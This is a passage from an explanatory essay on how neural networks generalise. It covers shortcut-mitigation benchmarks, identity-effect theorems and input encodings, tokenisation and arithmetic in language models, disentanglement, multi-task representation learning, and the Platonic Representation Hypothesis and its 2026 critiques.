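When Gourabathina and colleagues chose the settings without any group information, Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting did substantially worse than ordinary training on GRACE. Their own method, MARLA, finds the directions in feature space along which low-confidence examples vary most, and lets the last layer change only along those. It had the best worst-group accuracy here on five of seven datasets. On the two clinical datasets, it improved on ordinary training by 0.9 and 6.1 points. MARLA will need testing by people who didn't design it.

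### Eight exceptions instead of hundreds

Most of these results come from benchmarks whose validation data contain enough exceptions to tune a method properly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods in conditions closer to those of a small medical study. It used five image datasets. Four had two versions each, and every version had 1,000 pictures, with only 8 training and 2 validation pictures in each rare group. The fifth had 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which follicle size was a natural shortcut. The networks were small and were not pre-trained.

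Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods that start from an explanation of what the network is using. P-ClArC finds the direction in feature space that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the prediction for an unsmiling person from "not smiling" to "smiling", the picture with the bolder watermark is added with the label "not smiling".

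Averaging their results over all nine versions gives these gains in accuracy, where each of the four groups counts equally:

| Method | Information supplied | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | group labels | 4.2 points |
| Group DRO | group labels | 6.6 points |
| P-ClArC | group labels | 10.6 points |
| RR-ClArC | group labels | 14.3 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | a teacher's answers | 19.4 points |

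These results do not establish a general ranking of the methods. In eight of the nine cases, last-layer retraining had only 32 pictures to fit on, and they came from the training set, which Kirichenko and colleagues advise against. On the follicles, where it had 372, it gained 10.2 points and had the best worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although it normally replaces ordinary training from the beginning. The winning method had access to knowledge the others lacked, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Sidney Bender had also helped to develop the winning method.

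To test what happens when the groups are unknown, Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps of the image regions the network relied on. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. When a group has two validation pictures, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing settings. In a few cases a method scored higher with the inferred labels than with the true ones, probably by luck.

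### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, and the methods that do well on it are given information that identifies it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues studied what happens when there are several. In one of their datasets, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car usually match the type of car. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut often increased its reliance on the other.

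The two-feature model shows one way this can happen. Suppose it has a second shortcut, also of scale 5 and right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the first. After ten steps, each shortcut contributes about 1.9. If one is removed before training, the other reaches 2.5 in the same ten steps. Together, the two shortcuts reduce the loss on the matching examples faster, so each stops growing sooner than it would alone. Similarly, knee X-ray networks that lost one cue began using another they had not been using.

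Refitting the last layer on data balanced for the background has the same limitation. If the object beside the car still matches the type in 95% of those pictures, the regression will still give weight to the object. Balancing for both cues requires filling eight groups instead of four, and the rarest groups contain cars with both the wrong background and the wrong object. If the two mismatches are independent, such cars make up 0.25% of the pictures of each type, or about one country car in 400.

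## Letters and digits: how the encoding decides what can be learned

The Waterbirds networks had features that described the bird but gave them too little weight. A network can also miss the intended rule because of its input encoding, even when the training data contain no shortcuts or wrong labels.

Suppose people hear that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. Asked about YY and YZ, most people immediately say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appeared in the examples. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper prove in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) that a broad class of neural networks can't draw this conclusion when the letters arrive in a standard encoding. Such rules, which linguists call identity effects, occur in real languages. English speakers, for example, may say "salad salad" to mean lettuce salad rather than fruit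 salad.

### A swap that leaves the training data unchanged

The proof uses a swap, written τ, that leaves a word's first letter alone but turns a second letter Y into Z and a second letter Z into Y. So YY becomes YZ, while AG stays AG. Let L(D, w) be the rating that a word w gets from a model trained on the data D. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The swap leaves the training data unchanged: τ(D) = D.
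2. The learning algorithm is invariant to the swap. If we apply the swap to both the training data and the test word, the rating stays the same: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The data meet condition 1 because no training word contains Y or Z. Since YZ is the swapped form of YY, the result takes one line:

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

The trained model rates the two words alike, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

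Networks usually start from random weights, so their ratings vary from run to run. "Alike" then means that the two ratings have the same probability distribution. In a single run one word will usually score higher, but it is equally likely to be either one.

Whether a network meets condition 2 depends largely on how the letters are encoded.

### One lamp per letter

The standard choice is one-hot encoding. Each letter becomes a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. A two-letter word joins two of these lists into one list of 52. AA has 1s at positions 1 and 27, AG at 1 and 33, YY at 25 and 51, and YZ at 25 and 52.

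Inputs 51 and 52 are always zero during training. The network's first layer multiplies each input by a set of weights, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights for these two inputs keep their starting values. After training, YY and YZ therefore differ only in which of these starting values they use, and those are random numbers drawn from the same distribution.

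A person given the same input as the network would do no better. A fully connected network has no information about which lamps belong together, so for a fair comparison the person must see a panel with its lamps shuffled and unlabelled. They could learn which pairs of lamps mean "good", but could not know that lamps 25 and 51 stand for the same letter. People who read YY on a page can see that the two shapes are identical, and one-hot encoding discards that information.

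This problem remains even if each letter is spread over all 26 numbers, as long as the vectors for different letters are at right angles to one another. The theorem covers any encoding with this property, because gradient descent changes the first layer only in the directions of the training inputs, and Y and Z are at right angles to all of those.

Overlap between the letters' codes can help. In the distributed encoding that Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested, each letter's code has 26 bits, of which three, chosen at random, are set to 1. With 24 training letters, there is roughly an 85% chance that every bit set in Y's code is also set in the code of at least one training letter. The network can learn from those letters that bit 4 of the first letter goes with bit 4 of the second, and so build its output for YY from parts it has seen. Swapping Y and Z would now disturb weights that training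 has shaped, so the proof no longer applies.

### What the networks did

To test the theory, Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three hidden layers on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random non-matching ones. They repeated each experiment 40 times with new training words and new encodings, except for the one-hot encoding, which stayed the same.

Nearly all the networks learned the training words almost perfectly. With one-hot vectors, and with random vectors at right angles to each other, their ratings of new words showed no discernible pattern. With the distributed encoding, they rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but the ratings were still far from 1 for the good words and 0 for the bad ones. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, showed the same contrast but more weakly.

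The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that a network can't extend a rule such as "any letter, followed by the same letter" beyond its training examples unless it has something like variables. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether partial success counts against him. It seems weak evidence either way, because a network that compares the two letters' codes one unit at a time will tend to favour YY without representing the rule. Such a network should fail on a letter whose code uses only units that were never active in training.

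A network trained by gradient descent can also be made to fail with any encoding of this length. The 24 training letters span at most 24 of the 26 dimensions, which leaves at least two directions at right angles to all of them. If α and β are two such vectors, the network will rate the "words" αα and αβ alike, for the same reason as before. One can object that this test is unfair, because neither vector has to stand for a letter. A distributed encoding therefore makes the failure less likely to affect real letters, but doesn't remove it.

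### A better digit reader makes the next task harder

In practice, a network often gets its input from another network. Brugiapaglia and colleagues built one network that took an image of a handwritten digit and output ten probabilities, one for each possible digit. A second network took the probabilities for two images and classified the digits as the same or different. They trained the second network on 2,400 pairs of images showing digits from 0 to 7, and included 8s and 9s in the test.

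The researchers compared a digit reader trained on its images once with one trained on them twelve times, which had the lowest held-out loss. A second network, which takes the reader's output as its input, generalised better to 8s and 9s with the poorer reader. A very good reader outputs a probability near 1 for the right digit and near 0 for the others, which is almost a one-hot vector. A mediocre reader gives an 8 some probability of being a 3 or a 5, so its output overlaps with the outputs for digits the second network has learned.

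The benefit was less clear for LSTMs, which rated 88 and 99 highly but also raised their ratings of mismatched pairs. Both versions did extremely well on new images of the digits 0 to 7, so a held-out test with only those digits would not have revealed the problem. Choosing the digit reader by its own benchmark score would have given the next task the worse encoding.

### Which assumptions matter

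The theorem applies only when the distribution of the starting weights doesn't change under the swap. Independent draws from one bell curve meet this condition, as does setting every weight to zero. A programmer could get around the theorem by giving each letter's second-position weights the opposite sign to its first-position weights. Identical letters, even Y and Y, would then cancel out from the start, but only because the programmer had built the rule into the weights.

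The proof also depends on the optimiser. For plain gradient descent, it covers all encodings whose vectors are at right angles. Adam, a popular variant, scales each weight's step using that weight's own past gradients, so it can behave differently when a letter's code is spread over many inputs. For Adam, Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove the result only for swaps that exchange inputs or flip their signs, which is enough for one-hot vectors. In the experiments, LSTMs trained with Adam also failed on the other encoding with vectors at right angles, so this gap in the proof may matter little in practice.

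A bigger exception is a network that applies the same weights to both letters. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state a version of the theorem for recurrent networks, which do this, but it seems too strong. Let c(Y) and c(Z) be the lists of numbers that the shared first layer computes for Y and Z. Training leaves both at their random starting values, so they differ. Suppose the rest of the network rates a word by how close its two lists are. YY gets the highest rating, because c(Y) − c(Y) is zero whatever the weights are, and YZ gets a lower one. The network therefore tells the words apart even though it meets the theorem's conditions. The last step of the proof swaps Y and Z in the second position only, which isn't valid when the same random weights are also applied to the first letter.

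The lamp panel doesn't show which inputs stand for the same letter, and shared weights supply that information. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), lists weight sharing, copying and special symbols for repeated sounds among the known remedies. But the LSTMs had shared weights and still failed with one-hot vectors, so making the rule learnable doesn't ensure that training finds it.

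*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) makes a similar case using a task Marcus introduced in 1998, copying a binary number. If every training number is even, the last digit is always 0, and an ordinary network tends to fail on odd numbers. People naturally copy every digit the same way. A network that used the same weights to copy the digit at each position could learn from the other digits how to copy a 1.

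D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2023), in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning*, extend the negative result to graph neural networks, which compute each node's features by combining those of its neighbours. These networks also process both letters with the same weights, so the same doubt applies. The paper also proves that such networks can distinguish graphs made of two equal rings from graphs made of two unequal ones. The task is again to tell whether two parts are identical, but here the parts differ in structure rather than in arbitrary codes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

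### How a language model receives a number

Language models receive text as tokens, each with its own learned vector. At the start of training, the vectors for 766 and 767 are no more related than those for Y and Z.

Most developers build the list of tokens by byte pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats until the list is long enough. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's list, built this way, had single tokens for some three-digit strings but not others, with no clear structure apart from a few patterns such as multiples of ten. Two four-digit numbers could therefore split in different places, depending on which strings were common in the text used to build the list.

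Later developers used fixed rules to split numbers into tokens. The PaLM, Llama and Mistral models of 2022 and 2023 received each digit as a separate token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left.

Larger chunks make the encoded text shorter, which saves computation. They also expand the addition table from 100 ordered pairs of single digits to a million ordered pairs of three-digit chunks. But a model that adds in larger chunks has to carry across fewer boundaries.

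The direction of the cut matters as well. Take 1234 + 8766 = 10000. Cut from the left, the sum becomes

123|4 + 876|6 = 100|00

and cut from the right it becomes

1|234 + 8|766 = 10|000

When 1234 + 8766 = 10000 is split into three-digit chunks from the left, the leading chunks 123 and 876 are in tens, but the leading chunk of the answer, 100, is in hundreds. Adding 123 and 876 gives 999 tens, and 4 + 6 makes one more, for a total of 1,000 tens. The model must write this as 100 and leave the last zero for the next token. When the numbers are split from the right, the place values line up. The last chunks add to 234 + 766 = 1,000, so the model writes 000 and carries 1, and the first chunk is 1 + 8 + 1 = 10.

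### Commas that change the answer

Singh and Strouse tested the effect on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface accepted text but not tokens, so they added commas, as in 8,302,080, to force the digits to be grouped from the right. Each problem asked for the sum of two numbers with seven to nine digits, after eight solved examples in the same format. On 90 problems, the commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for the March version of GPT-4.

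Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places. This suggests that the benefit didn't come from how common commas are in written numbers, since numbers like 8#302#080 are rare. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens helped by giving a model extra steps of computation. They put separators where the left-hand cut would fall, or added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the accuracy gained with commas, and separators in the wrong places often reduced accuracy.

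They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems and sorted the results by the length of the answer. In 900 problems, the answer was the same length as at least one of the two numbers, and the model got 56 wrong without commas. In the other 400, a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers, as in the example above, and the model got 367 wrong without commas, an accuracy of 8.25%. In almost all of these 367 errors, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. With commas, the model got only 25 of the 1,300 problems wrong.

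Misaligned place values can't be the whole explanation, though. In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the two numbers had different lengths, so their chunks didn't line up when cut from the left. Even if all 56 mistakes fell among those 600, the model still got more than 90% of those problems right. It could apparently handle two misaligned numbers, as long as the answer lined up with one of them.

The number of carries had no clear effect either, although people find carries difficult. Singh and Strouse take the regular fourth-digit error as a sign that the model followed some systematic procedure instead of recalling similar sums. This is plausible, but nobody has identified the procedure, and the regularity alone doesn't show how the model adds.

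They didn't train any models themselves. A decisive test would require training the same network on the same text with different ways of splitting numbers into tokens, which is expensive. The comparison is also hard to make fair, because with three-digit chunks the same number of tokens covers more text.

### Reasoning steps and calculators

The models could convert between the two formats when asked. When the solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to restate a problem with commas before answering, it was nearly as accurate as when the commas were there from the start. Asking only for commas in the answer helped less, so the model needed the problem's numbers repeated in the better format.

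This is a simple use of reasoning steps, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The encoding had made the information hard to use in a single pass, just as raw pixels make it hard to read the time from a picture of a clock. No information was missing, since the digits are the same before and after the restatement.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was much less sensitive to how numbers were split into tokens than the March version, but sensitivity rose again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models overcome the encoding more easily and that Turbo was smaller, but OpenAI hadn't published the models' sizes.

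With a calculator or a code interpreter, a model only has to copy the digits into the program and the result back into its answer. A reasoning model can rewrite a sum digit by digit before solving it. For a current model with either aid, the direction of the cut should therefore matter much less than it did in 2023, though this is an inference from how the aids work and from the restatement experiment, not a measurement of current models. The encoding could still matter when a model has to give a number immediately, or when it fails to identify a step as arithmetic worth checking.

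### Giving each digit its place

Even with one token per digit, a model has to identify which digits belong in the same column. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, have little built-in ability to track order, so developers usually add information about each token's position. One method is a position embedding, a learned vector for each position in the text. But a digit's position in the text doesn't determine its place value, which also depends on where the number begins and how long it is.

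McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, count positions from the start of each number instead. They call these Abacus embeddings. They also write every number backwards, with the units first, as earlier researchers had done. The model can then carry as it goes, whereas a model that writes the leading 1 of 10000 first has to know the result of every carry beforehand. The same sum looks like this:

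| Token | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | + | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | = | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All the units digits share position 1, all the tens digits share position 2, and so on.

Embeddings trained only on short numbers would have the same problem as the letter Y. If no number had more than 20 digits, the vector for the fiftieth place would keep its random starting value. McLeish and colleagues avoid this by starting the count at a random point between 1 and 100 during training, with the same start for all numbers in a batch. Short numbers then train the vectors for about 120 places. In the test, the count starts at 1.

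The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20 million additions of numbers with up to 20 digits, using one graphics card for a day. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. On longer problems, with numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings was 92.9% accurate. Accuracy reached 99.1% when the network also reused its layers several times and received the original input again at each layer. The models could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length, while the best earlier work had reached two and a half times the training length.

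An earlier method put the place into the text itself. In

a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9

the letter *a* marks units, *b* tens and *c* hundreds, so this is 576 + 361 = 937. It helps, but it doubles the length of the answer. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. Some models trained this way were almost perfect at adding 100-digit numbers, while others got every 90-digit sum wrong.

The improvement from Abacus embeddings didn't carry over to every task. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, and compared Abacus embeddings with FIRE, a strong method based on the distance between tokens. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, models with Abacus embeddings sorted 68.6% of lists correctly, against 55.3% with FIRE. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, the figures were 9.7% with Abacus embeddings and 21.4% with FIRE. Abacus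 embeddings encode a digit's position within its number, but not the number's position in the list.

The researchers didn't test natural language, where the same digits may be a quantity, a year or a telephone number, and people write the largest place first. So the experiment shows that a lack of place information was a major obstacle for these small models, but it doesn't show how much this affects a general language model.

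Some encodings avoid digits. In 2023, Siavash Golkar and colleagues proposed representing every number by one fixed vector multiplied by the number's value. Nearby numbers then get nearby codes, which suits measurements such as temperature but suits exact arithmetic less well, since 1,234,567 and 1,234,568 become almost indistinguishable. Singh and Strouse point out that the method works only when the output is purely numerical.

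### One travelling-salesman problem, two graphs

Place value gives numbers an obvious structure to encode. For many other problems the designer has more freedom. A grid puzzle, for example, can be given to a model as text or as an image. In *Towards a Generic Representation of Combinatorial Problems for Learning-Based Approaches*, Boisvert, Verhaeghe and Cappart (2024) studied how to encode combinatorial problems, which involve choosing values for variables while satisfying constraints.

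They wanted one encoding for all such problems, so that researchers wouldn't need to design a new network for each. Their encoding turns a problem into a graph with nodes for variables, values, constraints and operations, plus one node for the whole problem. For example, the constraint 3x₁ ≤ 4x₂ becomes a "≤" node. Markers for its left and right sides connect it to "multiply by 3" and "multiply by 4", which connect to x₁ and x₂ respectively. An older general encoding could lose the 3 and the 4, whereas each graph in the new encoding corresponds to at most one problem.

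A graph neural network then had to answer a yes-or-no question about each problem. For the travelling-salesman problem, the question was whether a round trip through all the cities exists below a given cost. The researchers placed 20 to 40 cities at random, computed the cost of the best trip, and made two versions of each problem. The limit was 2% above that cost in one version, where the answer is yes, and 2% below it in the other, where the answer is no, so guessing gets half of them right.

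They described the distances in two ways. A table constraint lists the allowed combinations, here presumably each pair of cities with its distance. An element constraint looks up a value in a list by its position. Both define the same problem, but for 40 cities the table version produced a graph with 5,661 nodes and 28,322 connections, while the element version produced one with 1,841 nodes and 13,042 connections.

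| Problem | Network designed for the problem | Older general encoding | New general encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, element | 96.3% | 50.0% | 91.4% |
| Travelling salesman, table | 96.3% | 50.0% | 84.5% |
| Logical satisfiability | 94.3% | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| Graph colouring | 77.0% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Knapsack | 98.8% | 50.0% | 97.9% |

The older encoding's scores of exactly 50% resemble the result for YY and YZ. In the satisfiability data, each solvable problem has an unsolvable partner that differs only in whether one variable is negated. If an encoding loses the negation, the two become the same graph, and any model must be wrong about one of them. Graph colouring has only constraints of the form "these two differ", so the older encoding loses nothing important there.

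Both travelling-salesman graphs contain the information needed to answer, so something else must explain the seven-point difference between them. Boisvert and colleagues attribute it to the size of the table version, which makes training harder. They then tested the networks, without retraining, on problems with 60, 80 and 100 cities. The element version generalised far better than the table version. The new encoding also generalised better than the network designed for the problem, even though that network had scored higher on problems of the original size.

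Each network trained on a single graphics card for at most four days, so more computation might narrow the gap between the two versions. The specialised network sometimes generalised better than the general one. On knapsack problems, which ask how much value fits into a bag of limited capacity, it handled larger instances well. In a preliminary analysis, Boisvert and colleagues traced this to its use of a weighted sum to combine information from neighbouring nodes. The total weight and value of the items in the bag are computed the same way.

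## Learning a representation from data alone

In the encoding examples, a person knew something useful about the problem, such as which digits belong in the same column, and built it into the input. But nobody can write down everything that would help with photographs or speech. Because unlabelled data are easy to collect, researchers have long hoped that a network could learn a good representation from the data alone.

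### Two causes that can be mixed without trace

Suppose a program draws discs and chooses each disc's size and horizontal position independently. A representation of the drawings could have one number for size and another for position. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, meaning that changing one underlying property changes only one number. A model trained later on a task that depends only on size could ignore the position number.

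Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the pictures alone can't in general reveal this representation. The disc program shows why. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the position, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let both follow a bell curve. The probability density of a pair is

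p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) × e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are also independent and follow bell curves, but they mix the two causes. If a disc grows by one unit without moving, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71.

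A second drawing program could start from u₁ and u₂, work out the size and position from them, and draw the disc. It would produce the same pictures as the first program, with the same frequencies. A network trained only on the pictures can't distinguish the two programs, so nothing in its data favours size and position over the two mixtures. The same is true for any angle other than 45 degrees.

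The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent causes z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. If the causes are spread evenly over a square, one such function stretches each cause into a bell curve, rotates the pair, and squeezes the results back into the square. Rotation alone would be detectable, because it would turn the square into a diamond. The letter theorem also relied on a change that the training data could not reveal.

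Locatello and colleagues conclude that a disentanglement method needs an inductive bias and data that suit it, not that disentanglement is hopeless in practice. Films could provide suitable data, for example. When a disc slides sideways without growing, z₂ changes and z₁ doesn't, whereas u₁ and u₂ both change. A method that favors representations in which as few numbers as possible change between frames would therefore select size and position.

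### Twelve thousand networks

The theorem would matter little if existing methods happened to have the right bias. Locatello and colleagues tested six of them, all based on the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and the other redraws the picture from them. Each method adds a penalty or limit meant to separate the causes, often by pushing the ten numbers to be independent. The researchers trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of method, dataset (seven), strength of the penalty or limit (six) and random seed (50). The datasets contained simple images such as drawn shapes and 3D models of cars. The researchers knew what varied in these images, so they could score how well each model separated the causes.

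On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, and a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Someone without labels can't pick out the lucky runs either. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between the disentanglement scores and quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructed its input images. Settings chosen on a labelled dataset hardly helped on a different one, where they did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the disentanglement score also changed. The figure rose to 80.7% when the dataset and the score stayed the same, but that requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

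The researchers also tested whether disentangled representations made later learning faster. They trained classifiers to recover the true causes from the ten numbers, then divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. One of the classifiers was a set of decision trees, which typically split on one number at a time and so should benefit more than most learners when each cause has its own number.

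The ratio is an odd measure, however, because a representation that gives 40% accuracy after both 100 and 10,000 examples gets a perfect 1, while one that gives 80% and then 95% gets 0.84. Since none of the methods separated the causes reliably, the study also couldn't show what a well-disentangled representation would do. Locatello and colleagues say their negative result might change with other models, such as ones trained with some labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes only that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples that later tasks need.

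### What one task leaves out

Labels from a single task don't identify a representation that is useful for other tasks either. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Baxter (1995) points out that if the only task is to recognise a handwritten 1, the best representation outputs "yes" for every picture of a 1 and "no" for everything else. A learner that received this output would need just one example of each kind. But the representation would be useless for recognising a 7 or a letter of the alphabet, and the task of recognising a 1 provides no reason to reject it.

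Baxter concludes that the information that identifies a good representation is spread over many related tasks. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, also called *Learning Internal Representations*, he likewise argues that researchers who choose good features for character recognition get much of their knowledge from similar problems. A program with access to those problems might therefore find the features itself.

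His model splits a network in two. All the tasks share one part, which computes the representation, and each task has its own small output part. For n tasks, the number of examples m that each task needs is at most

m = O(a + b/n)

where O means "up to a constant factor". The constant a reflects how many output functions the learner has to choose from, and b how many representations. For neural networks they grow roughly with the number of weights in each part. Every task has to pay for its own output part, but all the tasks together pay for the representation. With a = 100, b = 10,000 and the constant factor set to 1, the numbers are:

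| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 |

Once the representation is good enough for new tasks of the same kind, each new task needs only about *a* examples, here 100. But the guarantee for new tasks requires about *b* training tasks, which in this example means 10,000 tasks and about a million examples. Learning the representation would save examples overall only after about a hundred new tasks. Baxter points out that the bound covers the worst case and expects far fewer training tasks to be enough in practice.

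He tested the idea on a ring of ten pixels showing a bar one to four pixels long. Each task assigned "yes" or "no" to each length, regardless of the bar's position, which allows 14 tasks after excluding the two that give every length the same answer. As the number of tasks rose, the network needed fewer examples of each. A representation learned from one task clearly separated bars of three and four pixels but barely distinguished bars of one and two. A network can learn a task without distinguishing between lengths that have the same answer.

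The problem of the two mixtures remains with Baxter's tasks, but it doesn't need to be solved if the output part is a weighted sum. A weighted sum can recover size from u₁ and u₂ as easily as from z₁ and z₂, so a mixed representation can serve every task equally well. This may be one reason disentanglement made so little difference to later learning.

A more serious limit is that the new tasks have to come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a network learns to make fifty diagnoses from X-rays pooled from two hospitals, and all fifty conditions are more common at the same hospital. Which hospital an X-ray came from is then a useful feature for every task, and the shared representation will probably include it. Adding tasks protects against features that help with only one task, but not against a shortcut that helps with all of them.

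### Neighbours among pictures and captions

Predicting the next word in a huge collection of text involves a wide range of tasks, from grammar to arithmetic, so large-scale pretraining might have supplied the variety that Baxter asked for. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claiming that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows.

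Their main explanation is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. They add that larger models can come closer to the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues check whether the same items are close together in both. They take 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they find the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average of

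(number of items on both lists) / 10

which is 1 if the models always agree and about 0.01 if they are unrelated.

Better language models agreed more with vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with each other. But the agreement score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, so the two lists shared fewer than two items out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the agreement is weak or is strong but obscured by noise.

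Even perfect agreement of this kind would not mean that the models had recovered the separate causes. Rotating a representation leaves all distances unchanged, so a model that uses size and position and a model that uses the two mixtures would have the same neighbours and score 1.

### Replies from 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity measures automatically favour large models. Models with more features per example look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the score each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually gave.

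This removed much of the apparent convergence in measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. With linear CKA, the best-known of these, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

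Even comparing nearest neighbours may be a coarse test. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are about 1% of the collection, so a picture of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours just because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many cars in the collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but captions that name the same make in the language model.

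Enlarging the collection makes the test harder, which could lower any score, but scores stayed stable for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. When Koepke and colleagues instead expanded the neighbourhood to 1% of the larger collection, the agreement between image and text models also held up. The models place cars near other cars but differ on which cars are most alike.

It's less clear whether better language models are still moving closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that vision and language models still agree far less with each other than with models of their own kind. The two studies differ more on the trend than on the size of the gap.

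Models' representations can also agree before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 for versions with random weights. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so neither number means much alone. The comparison still shows that models with similar architectures can have similar representations without having learned anything about the world.

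### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance implies better representations. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, and plotting a single neuron's output at every pixel shows what that neuron contributes.

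One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 at a time, visitors picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. The skull emerged this way without anyone setting out to make it. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave random weights to a second network with the same layout. They trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's pixels, and its picture looks identical to the first.

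The neurons in the two networks behave differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it just distorts the picture.

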